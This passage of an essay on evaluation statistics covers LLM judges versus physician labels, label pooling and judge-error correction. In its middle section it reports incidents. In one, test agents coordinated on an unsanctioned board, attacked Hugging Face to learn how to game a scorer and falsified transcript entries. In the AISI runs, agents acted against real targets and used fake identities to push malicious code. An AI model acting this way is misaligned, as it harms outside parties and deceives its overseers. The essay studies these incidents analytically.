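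The higher figure already seemed too high, because GPT-5.4-nano flagged 64.0% of the standard answers to diagnostic cases with complete information, where a definitive diagnosis may be what a physician wants. Afrasyab then used the physicians' scores to find out which judge was closer to medical opinion.

### Three samples for the physicians

The physicians, whom Afrasyab does not name, saw only the case and the answer, not the model, the prompt or either judge's verdict. They could mark an answer as impossible to judge. Afrasyab gave them three sets.

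| Set | How Afrasyab chose the answers | Physicians' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 120 answers | Balanced across models and prompts | Majority called 6.7% unsafe; GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44% |
| 90 answers | Extra answers that GPT-5.4-nano flagged and Sonnet passed | All 46 usable disagreements safe |
| 72 answers | Degraded cases and riskier prompts, chosen without regard to the judges' labels | Majority called 6 of 66 usable answers unsafe |

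The physician majority called 8 of the 120 answers unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 8, but also about 45 that the majority considered safe, so only 15% of its flags matched the majority's judgment.

Where the judges disagreed in the set of 90, the physicians sided with Sonnet, the more lenient judge, on all 46 usable cases. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4-nano flags too much, but weaker evidence that Sonnet misses no unsafe answers. Finding none among 46 is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. If the 46 were typical of all 1,147 answers the judges disagreed on, Sonnet could still have passed around 70 unsafe ones. The physicians found 21 of the 90 answers cut off or otherwise impossible to judge. Both judges had flagged a disproportionate number of these, so the sample lost many of the answers most likely to be unsafe.

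Neither set was well suited to measuring the judge's sensitivity, because unsafe answers were scarce and Afrasyab had built both sets around the judge's own labels. If, for example, physicians look for unsafe answers only among those a judge has flagged, the judge's measured sensitivity will be 100% however poor it really is, because the sample excludes every unsafe answer it missed.

Afrasyab therefore chose the 72 answers by case and prompt alone. Some came from a prompt that ordered the model to commit to a definitive answer, which made unsafe answers more likely. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6 answers that most physicians called unsafe, and 27 of the 60 that most physicians called safe. Its estimated sensitivity is 100%, but with only 6 unsafe cases the confidence interval extends down to 61%. Even with that prompt, this set had fewer unsafe answers than the first, which had 8, so its advantage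 is in how the answers were selected. Sonnet had scored only 44 of these answers, and only one of those was unsafe, which is too few to estimate its sensitivity.

### An unreliable physician

One physician labelled 5.8% of the 120-answer set unsafe, and later 87.8% of the 90-answer set. Afrasyab excluded this physician's labels for the 90-answer set.

The jump alone would not have justified the exclusion, because the second set contained many answers that GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and a conscientious physician might have found more problems there. The stronger evidence was that the physician gave almost word-for-word the same reasons on 79 of the 90 answers and marked none as cut off, while the two colleagues marked 17 and 19 as cut off. Those colleagues also agreed with each other on 97.1% of the answers they could judge.

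The exclusion probably made little difference to the main finding, because both remaining physicians called the 46 disputed answers safe and would have outvoted the third on every one. But if Afrasyab had counted an answer as unsafe whenever any physician flagged it, one careless set of labels could have made GPT-5.4-nano look accurate. If each answer had gone to only one physician, there would have been no second set of labels to compare with the first.

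Such checks are often impossible in medical evaluations. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three.

A rater whose verdicts are unusual may still be reliable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, another preprint by Afrasyab from the same month, two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 answers to messages that had been cut short. One considered 52% appropriate and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that one may expect a model to ask for clarification before advising, while the other accepts conditional advice that acknowledges the uncertainty. Both positions are defensible, and excluding the stricter clinician would have made the models look safer. Identical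 reasons and overlooked truncation are better grounds for excluding raters because they show how carefully the raters worked, regardless of their verdicts.

### Pooling the judge's labels with the physicians'

A developer with many judge labels and a few physician labels might want to merge them into one rate. The example below uses hypothetical label counts and assumes that the rates from the 120-answer set, 44% for GPT-5.4-nano and 6.7% for the physicians, hold in larger samples.

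With 1,000 judge labels and 120 physician labels, there are 440 unsafe verdicts from the judge and 8 from the physicians, so the pooled rate is 448 out of 1,120, or 40%. If the developer then pays for 1,000 physician labels instead of 120, the physicians contribute 67 unsafe verdicts and the pooled rate falls to 507 out of 2,000, or about 25%, even though the model's answers are no safer.

The pooled rate is a weighted average:

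pooled rate = *w* × judge rate + (1 − *w*) × physician rate

Here *w* is the judge's share of all labels. It is 1,000/1,120, or 0.89, in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Unless the two rates are equal, the pooled rate is closer to the rate from whichever source supplies more labels.

This can make equally safe systems look different. If systems A and B have the same judge rate and the same physician rate, the difference between their pooled rates is

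apparent gap = (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) × (judge rate − physician rate)

With the weights above, the gap is 0.39 × 37.3, or nearly 15 points. Pooling can even reverse a ranking, as system C shows.

| System | Judge labels | Judge rate | Physician labels | Physician rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 44% | 120 | 6.7% | 40% |
| B | 1,000 | 44% | 1,000 | 6.7% | 25% |
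| C | 1,000 | 40% | 120 | 5% | 36% |

System C is safer than system B according to both the judge and the physicians, yet its pooled rate is 11 points higher.

A confidence interval does not reveal this problem. The usual 95% interval for system A's pooled rate runs from about 37% to 43%, which excludes both the judge's rate and the physicians' rate. More labels would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to either. The pooled rate has no clear estimand, since it describes neither the rate the judge would give across all the answers nor the rate physicians would give.

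Using the same mix of labels for every system would remove the gap between A and B, but the resulting rate would still depend on the mix. Sound methods for combining the two sources use the physicians' labels as a calibration sample for the LLM judges' labels instead of counting both together.

Pooling judge and physician labels does little harm when the two nearly agree. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of whether models keep refusing unsafe requests from people who say they intend to treat themselves, a GPT-4o judge matched the physicians' agreed labels on 94.3% of 1,200 responses. The two physicians had agreed with each other on slightly fewer, 92.2%, before discussing their differences. The judge and the physicians differed on only 5.7% of responses, so their rates for any label differ by at most 5.7 points, and pooling cannot shift a rate by more than that. The judge was much less reliable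 on a small intermediate category of "leaky" responses, so the case for pooling is stronger for the clear cases.

### The direction of an effect and its size

In Afrasyab's study, the evidence prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence overall under both LLM judges. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the reduction appeared for all four models, and two rewordings of the prompt worked about as well as the original.

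Afrasyab also tested whether GPT-5.4-nano scored answers to the evidence prompt better only because of their section headings. On a smaller set of cases, it flagged 46.7% of standard answers and 22.9% of answers to the evidence prompt. The rate was 79.8% when a prompt used the same headings but told the answering model to commit to an answer, and 37.7% when a prompt used the headings without saying whether to commit. The headings alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the models probably did become more cautious.

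Afrasyab did not use the physicians' labels to estimate the effect of the prompt, and they provide little evidence of its direction. Of the 8 answers in the enriched set that at least one physician called unsafe, 7 came from the prompt that forced a commitment, 1 from the standard prompt and none from the evidence prompt. This pattern fits the judges' findings, but a difference of one answer between the standard and evidence prompts is not enough to confirm them.

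The effect fell from 24.7 points to 13.1, and the larger figure may mostly reflect a drop in false alarms. If a judge makes errors at the same rate under both prompts, the errors shrink the measured gap, as the earlier formula for two systems shows, so the true reduction would have to be larger than 24.7 points. That is hard to reconcile with a sample in which the physicians called only 6.7% of answers unsafe. More likely, GPT-5.4-nano raised false alarms more often on the confident answers that the standard prompt produced, and the evidence prompt removed many of those false alarms by making the models hedge.

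Afrasyab recommends reporting such effects as "directional and relative" rather than as calibrated rates, but the relative effect also depends on the judge. By GPT-5.4-nano's labels, the evidence prompt halved the number of unsafe answers. By Sonnet's labels, the unsafe share fell by 13.1 percentage points, which must be a reduction of at least three-quarters because Sonnet flagged so few answers overall. The prompt therefore looks less effective under Sonnet than under GPT-5.4-nano in percentage points, but more effective in proportion.

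Absolute rates are the least trustworthy results, but comparisons between models are also affected. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, Gemini's unsafe rate was 54 points higher than with Sonnet, while Grok's was less than 5 points higher. Much of the gap between Gemini and Grok under GPT-5.4-nano was therefore specific to that judge. This is a good reason to doubt GPT-5.4-nano's rankings, although Afrasyab considers it trustworthy for both rankings and direction. Each judge also shares a developer with one of the tested models.

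In a smaller additional test, Afrasyab inserted a finding that contradicted the rest of the case. The two judges disagreed even on the direction of the evidence prompt's effect on Gemini, which appeared harmful under GPT-5.4-nano's labels and helpful under Sonnet's. The average reduction across the four models was 19.3 points with GPT-5.4-nano as judge and 5.5 with Sonnet. Afrasyab treats this test as exploratory and does not claim that the prompt harmed Gemini.

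A model can also reduce unsafe overconfidence by refusing to commit when the evidence is sufficient, so a reduction is not necessarily an improvement. On 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information, the share with a correct diagnosis fell from 80.3% under the standard prompt to 50.3% under the evidence prompt. It fell by 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok and 58 for Gemini. Those four drops average 19 points, while the overall drop was 30, which implies that Gemini supplied about 40% to 50% of the pairs. The overall drop is therefore another weighted average that depends heavily on how many pairs each model supplied. A third LLM judge scored the diagnoses, and no physician has checked its labels.

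### Errors in both directions

LLM judges can be too lenient with medical answers, so the rates of inappropriate answers they report cannot be treated as upper limits. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four LLM judges considered 66% to 84% of the 50 answers appropriate. All four were more lenient than the clinician who accepted 52%, though only one was clearly more lenient than the clinician who accepted 70%. Afrasyab was a third rater, but the comparison with the stricter clinician does not depend on Afrasyab's labels. That clinician accepted only 74% of the answers that all four judges approved.

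The two preprints used different criteria and cases, so their results do not contradict each other. They show that it is unsafe to apply a correction from one study to another, even when the author and the tested models are the same.

*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) gives another example of leniency. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, gave the top rating to 61 of 88 pilot conversations (69.3%). Two medically trained annotators, after resolving their disagreements, gave it to 42 (47.7%). The study's headline measure of agreement would not have shown this leniency, because it counted the judge as correct if it matched either annotator. By that measure, agreement on safety guidance was 92.0%, but agreement with each annotator separately was only 65.9% and 76.1%.

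Another generous measure is "adjacent" agreement, which counts scores within one point of each other as agreeing. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report 79% to 93% adjacent agreement between a panel of LLM judges and licensed clinicians on scores from 1 to 5. A judge could score every conversation one point too high and still reach 100%. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because good agreement on completeness may not extend to safety.

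### Clinicians' preferences and their safety ratings

Even the same expert's labels can depend on what the expert is asked. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint from the Swiss university EPFL, compares two kinds of labels from a platform where clinicians evaluate medical answers. The clinicians see two answers without the models' names and choose the better one. They also rate each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, and a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

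The most useful evidence comes from 5,162 comparisons in which the same clinician chose one of two answers and rated both for harmlessness. The clinician rated the chosen answer safer in 54% of comparisons, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%.

The title claims somewhat more than these numbers support. Clinicians seldom preferred an answer that they considered more dangerous. When both answers seemed equally safe, they had to choose on some other basis and could reasonably prefer the clearer one. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer was safe, since a clinician who sees two dangerous answers still has to pick one. A model's win rate and its rate of safety failures therefore measure different things, even when both come from the same clinicians.

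Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call the first three "surface" features, which is debatable for completeness, because an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. The clinicians also rated clarity and completeness, so a good overall impression of an answer could have raised those ratings as well as their preference for it.

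The comparison between models is less convincing. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Elhassan and colleagues describe as more conservative. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most preferred model, so this contrast is weak evidence that clinicians favour dangerous models. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example, with a failure rate of 6.8% and the second-lowest preference score. However, the models did not answer the same cases, and some faced harder ones, so a model's failure rate could reflect its cases as much as its safety. The paired ratings avoid this problem because each clinician judged two answers to the same question.

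## An incident reconstructed from its records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had set up a test of whether agents would do this. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but many found a shared place to leave messages, and a large group then attacked Hugging Face.

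In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from its records, mainly transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning text it produced. They report that about 1,200 agents used the message board, about 700 of these joined the attack, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

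### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

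OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier board, which erased the messages there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

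OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld the exact number of agents it had launched and some details of how it trained the main model. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Outsiders can't verify this statement, but it is some evidence, since the three investigators would have had to change it if they disagreed with a cut. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

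The first transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were a poor sample. OpenAI had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the agents behind only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

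For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple text search for the board's address, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check and attributed 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. They conclude that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is slightly too confident, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Many transcripts also have gaps, so the records cover a little over 90% of the activity.

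### Where the counts come from

| Reported figure | Source | How the investigators got it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents on the board | Transcripts | Text search for the board's address |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | 1.2 million board entries | Programs that match text patterns |
| About 700 agents in the attack | About 1,300 transcripts | Classification by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model |
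| About 7% of transcripts with falsified entries | About 1,300 transcripts | Classification by GPT-5.6 Sol, then further analysis |
| 97 of 100 agents interested in the scoring system | Transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the peak | Labels from an AI analysis agent, which the investigators did not inspect closely |

The figure of 1,200 is the best supported of these because it is close to the 1,196 transcripts found by the text search. However, a search match shows only that an agent came into contact with the board, not that it contributed much.

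The message count depends more on the counting method. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which agents had split to fit the board's length limit. A second method, which started from the transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages, but Wijk and colleagues expect this number includes duplicates and messages that agents tried and failed to post.

The figure of 700 comes from an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a broad criterion that covered preparatory steps as well as the attack itself. The report doesn't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so its error rate is unknown. If it flagged every participant among the 1,300 agents but also a tenth of the others, the true number would be about 630. If it raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the participants, the true number would be 875. There is good evidence that hundreds of agents took part, but the count of 700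 could easily be off by a hundred or more.

The 7% is a minimum, representing 96 transcripts in which an agent made the record show a command it did not run or output the command did not produce. The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, so most of the content of those transcripts is probably sound. But the classifier missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. More skilful falsification would have been harder to detect, and the most successful kind would leave no trace in the transcript.

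Three people could not have read this material in six days, because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigation was largely independent of OpenAI's staff, but it relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts, mostly parts that the model had picked out. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Earlier studies found that models used as judges can favour models from their own family, and here GPT-5.6 Sol was labelling the behaviour of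 some agents that were copies of itself.

### Events, motives and causes

The records leave no serious doubt that the attack happened. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The evidence includes records from both the attackers' side and the victim's.

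The order of events is also fairly well established. Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them again. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours, and the investigators could not test the method on stretches with few known times. The main events were still far enough apart for their order to be clear. The main board started on 8 July, most of the agents using it joined the attack on 11 July, and early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

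Motives are harder to establish. The Decoder described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the automated scorer worked, so that agents could trick it. Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning, but 89 also showed an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts. When the AI analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This supports Wijk and colleagues' emphasis on the scorer, though the two accounts differ less than they appear to.

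According to their reasoning text, many agents tried to tamper with their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not built such a check. Someone who saw only a log of actions might have concluded that the agents were hiding from their human overseers, but the investigators found only rare and weak evidence of that. Written reasoning doesn't prove what caused an action, but here it makes avoiding disqualification a much more plausible motive than hiding from overseers.

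Anyone reconstructing an incident that they know ended in an attack can easily read every earlier message as a step towards it. Wijk and colleagues partly avoid this by showing that Hugging Face was a side project until 11 July, and that the agent that coordinated much of the earlier work took little interest in it. Their interpretation also changed as they saw more. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring term on the board was the name of a project phase, when it was an agent's name. They also discovered the falsified entries only on that visit, so a report written after the two days originally planned would have missed them.

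The reconstruction is weakest on causes. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack through the specified flaw, and the investigators think that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but their analysis includes only agents that reached the board. To measure the effect of impossible tasks, they would also need to know how many of the agents that did not reach the board had one.

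### An unknown denominator

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had already found an unsanctioned message board joined the attack, or 58%. This share is a poor guide to agents in general because it excludes those that hadn't found the board. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in these experiments. About 3.5% of them took part in the attack if there were 20,000, and about 0.8% if there were 90,000.

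Neither percentage would be the probability that an agent attacks a third party. The agents shared discoveries and assigned each other work, so their decisions were not independent, and for estimating that probability the incident is closer to one observation than to 700. If the agent that started the main board had given up an hour earlier, for example, far fewer agents might have taken part.

The incident's severity was also a reason that three outside researchers spent six days investigating it. Studying the worst cases is a sensible use of scarce time, but readers who treat those cases as typical will overestimate how common misbehaviour is. The investigation's agreed scope did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

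### The AISI test of 122 runs

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in a setting where it could count the runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, with seven models on two simulated networks. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs and reviewed all of them. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

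This result has a denominator because AISI knew how many runs it had started and examined the 112 uneventful ones as well. The rate is 10 in 122, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. AISI also reports how many runs and actions belonged to each of the two models involved. Since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, the rates by model follow:

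| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall rate depends on how often AISI ran each model, and would be 3.4% if every model were weighted equally. The rate for Mythos 5 is more meaningful, although with only 43 runs its interval is about 11% to 35%.

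These rates hold only under the conditions of the exercise. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which are normally active in public versions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its permitted scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post on the *Incident Report*, called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. He was writing with hindsight, and AISI, which had chosen those settings, did not anticipate behaviour this severe.

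The exercise was prospective in its cases and conditions but retrospective in its scoring, because AISI had planned to measure capability and identified the unsanctioned actions afterwards. The study therefore falls between the two rows in the grid of data origins and label sources. AISI also cut the runs short when it discovered the problem, which could have lowered the count. Some agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is wider than the reported intervals. AISI published these figures because something had gone wrong, and rates that attract notice in this way tend to be lower when the evaluation is repeated. A new set of runs, with "unsanctioned action" defined beforehand, would give a cleaner estimate.

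Even so, the 8.2% estimates something definite. Merging it with the Hugging Face figures, by adding 10 of 122 runs to 700 of 1,200 agents, gives 710 of 1,322, or 54%. But the first group is all the runs in an exercise, and the second is only the agents that had found the message board. As with the pooled clinical rate, it is unclear what the 54% estimates. The same is true of the 33% from averaging the two percentages.

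### Incident collections and changes in reporting

A list of incidents cannot be used in such a calculation because it has no denominator. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

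Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own evaluations. Its staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the ones they considered most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The number 44 therefore measures how many cases were available, detailed and interesting enough to include.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. None involved Google's or Meta's models. These differences more likely reflect how many incidents each company described in enough detail than how often its models misbehave, so using the list to rank companies would penalise those that disclose more.

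METR notes that none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the collection, and METR acknowledges it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The severity scores also depend partly on an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which placed each case within its severity tier, including seven from its own system card.

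*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys the entries that editors added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, so it can include events that happened earlier. The database also distinguishes incidents from reports about them. Its *AI agent systems* page shows 34 reports for a single espionage case, so a count of reports would measure press coverage rather than the number of incidents.

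Changes over time are the most tempting use of these collections and probably the least reliable. The expected number of reported incidents is roughly

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports

Suppose people use agents a million times a month, 0.3% of uses go wrong, and users report 5% of those failures, producing 150 reports. If a news story then makes people twice as likely to report a failure, the next month produces 300 reports, although the agents are no more dangerous. There would also be 300 if use or the failure rate had doubled instead, so it is impossible to tell from the count alone which of the three happened.

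The Loss of Control Observatory, for example, collects posts on X about AI systems that escape their users' control. According to the AI news site AInauten, its cases almost doubled from June to July 2026, to more than 300. News of the Hugging Face attack also broke in July, and users who read it may have been quicker to post about their own agents. The increase could still be partly real, since newer models may act more persistently, but we can't tell from the number of posts. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* has the same problem over a longer period. Its yearly chart, compiled from several databases and news reports, rises sharply after 2022, when both the use of language models and press interest in them grew.

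Disclosures also tend to cluster. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced new cases on the same day in August, adding to a "growing string of disclosures". AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds any, the number of known incidents will rise, even though the behaviour happened months ago. To compare periods fairly, researchers would need to run the same search, with the same criteria, on the records of both.

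### Rare and unforeseen harms

A planned test is a poor substitute for records when the harm is rare. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, a test of 122 runs will miss it about 99% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Few evaluations are that large, but the ExploitGym experiments may have been, and ordinary use certainly involves that many runs.

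The cooperation on the message board required many agents to be active at once and able to reach the same software. Testers who ran the agents one at a time would not have seen it, however many runs they did. A test designer would first have had to consider that agents might interact this way, but OpenAI had assumed they were isolated.

A single confirmed case can also settle some questions without a denominator. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents in separate test environments can cooperate to attack an outside company, which a developer might have denied before July. This holds whether the number of participants was 630 or 875. Such attacks may still be rare, but safety arguments often depend on the stronger claim that they do not happen. If a developer leaves out a safeguard on that basis, one well-documented failure is enough reason to reconsider the decision.

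Running the model repeatedly under similar conditions would recover some of the missing information, such as how often the behaviour recurs. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent investigators run the models involved, recreate similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could read the main model's transcripts but could not run it, because it was an unreleased research system that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

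## Correcting judge labels with a sample of expert labels

One argument against keeping an LLM judge's labels apart from expert labels is that doing so is wasteful if the judge agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. Two of the medical studies above come close to that standard. In *TAF-MED*, the judge agreed with the physicians' final labels slightly more often than the physicians had agreed with each other (94.3% against 92.2%). Zhao and colleagues' grader did at least as well as individual physicians on criteria about applying medical evidence (a kappa of 0.70 against 0.48 to 0.69).

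Both comparisons slightly favour the judge, because an agreed or majority label is less noisy than one physician's. If discussion settled each disagreement in *TAF-MED* in favour of one of the two physicians, the average physician matched the agreed labels on 96.1% of responses (92.2% plus half of the remaining 7.8%). That is slightly better than the judge, although the physicians had helped to set the labels. The judge was probably about as good as one physician.

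Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test, based on a modest set of annotated examples, for whether a researcher may use an LLM in place of a human annotator. They find that LLMs can sometimes replace people, and that closed models such as GPT-4o do better than the open ones they examined. A test like this is a much better basis for substitution than an impression that agreement is high. But a judge that is as good as a typical annotator can still give a misleading rate if its errors don't cancel out.

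### High agreement and false findings

Suppose a judge and the experts agree on 94 of 100 outputs, and the experts label 8 of the 100 harmful. The judge's labels give a harm rate of 2% if all six disagreements are misses and 14% if all six are false alarms. Labelling more outputs with the judge does not help if it keeps making the same kind of mistake, because only independent errors average out.

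Comparisons between systems also require the errors to be equal across systems. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows the danger with a hypothetical study of real essays. Trained raters had scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then averaged the scores of six LLM judges. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' weighted kappa with the raters was 0.66, which researchers commonly call "substantial" agreement. Yet across all the essays, the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019).

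The judges had overrated essays on one topic by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. These errors were small but consistent within a topic. After a correction based on the 120 human-scored essays, the difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). A safety researcher comparing four models could likewise mistake judge errors for a difference between the models.

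In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random noise makes even a small consistent bias stand out. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one case with a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37%, when it should have been 5%.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

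A judge's errors do not have to cancel out if researchers can measure them. Epidemiologists have long had this problem with screening tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation, which starts by regrouping the observed-rate formula from the jailbreak section:

judge rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

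Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (judge rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the rate at which the judge would flag outputs in a completely harmless set. The denominator scales up the remainder to account for harmful outputs that the judge misses. The judge in the invented table of 100 outputs had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97.8%. If it flags 10% of a new set, the estimated share of harmful outputs is (0.10 − 0.022) / 0.478, or about 16.3%.

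The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, so the correction is least reliable for the weakest judges, whose labels need it most. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between judges because it does not depend on how common harmful outputs are.

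### Two specificities for one judge

Afrasyab's clinical study shows how fragile the estimate can be. In the 120-answer set, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44% of the answers, including all 8 that most physicians called unsafe, so its sensitivity was 1.00. The paper's abstract gives the model's specificity as 0.55. With those figures, the estimate is (0.44 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.55, or −1.8%, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative.

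The mistake is mixing figures from two samples. The specificity of 0.55 comes from the 72-answer set, where the judge passed 33 of the 60 answers that most physicians called safe. In the 120-answer set, it passed about 67 of 112 such answers, for a specificity of about 0.60. Using that specificity, the estimate is (0.44 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60, or 6.7%.

The corrected rate matches the physicians' own rate, but this does not confirm the correction. The specificity and the 6.7% come from the same labels, so the formula has to return 6.7%. The two specificities are compatible, since the 95% confidence interval for 0.55 runs from 0.42 to 0.67. The example shows that a five-point difference in specificity, well within what chance could produce, can turn a plausible rate into a negative one.

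The correction is useful for answers that no expert has labelled, such as most of the 2,400 in Afrasyab's main comparison. With a judge specificity of 0.60, it changes the judge's rate from 49.3% to about 15% for the standard prompt, and from 24.7% to −26% for the evidence prompt.

A result of −26% is too far below zero to be a rounding error. A judge with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.60 should flag about 40% of answers even if all of them are harmless. The judge flagged only 24.7% of answers to the evidence prompt, so its specificity on those must have been at least 0.75. It flagged 12.0% of Grok's answers to the standard prompt, so its specificity there must have been at least 0.88. But it flagged 80.7% of Gemini's answers to the same prompt. If its specificity on those were also at least 0.88, more than three-quarters of them would be unsafe, which is very unlikely given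 how few answers the physicians called unsafe.

The 0.60 therefore averages over models and prompts on which the judge behaved very differently, so no single correction can fit them all. This also supports the earlier suspicion that GPT-5.4-nano raised more false alarms on the confident answers that the standard prompt produced.

### Uncertainty from two samples

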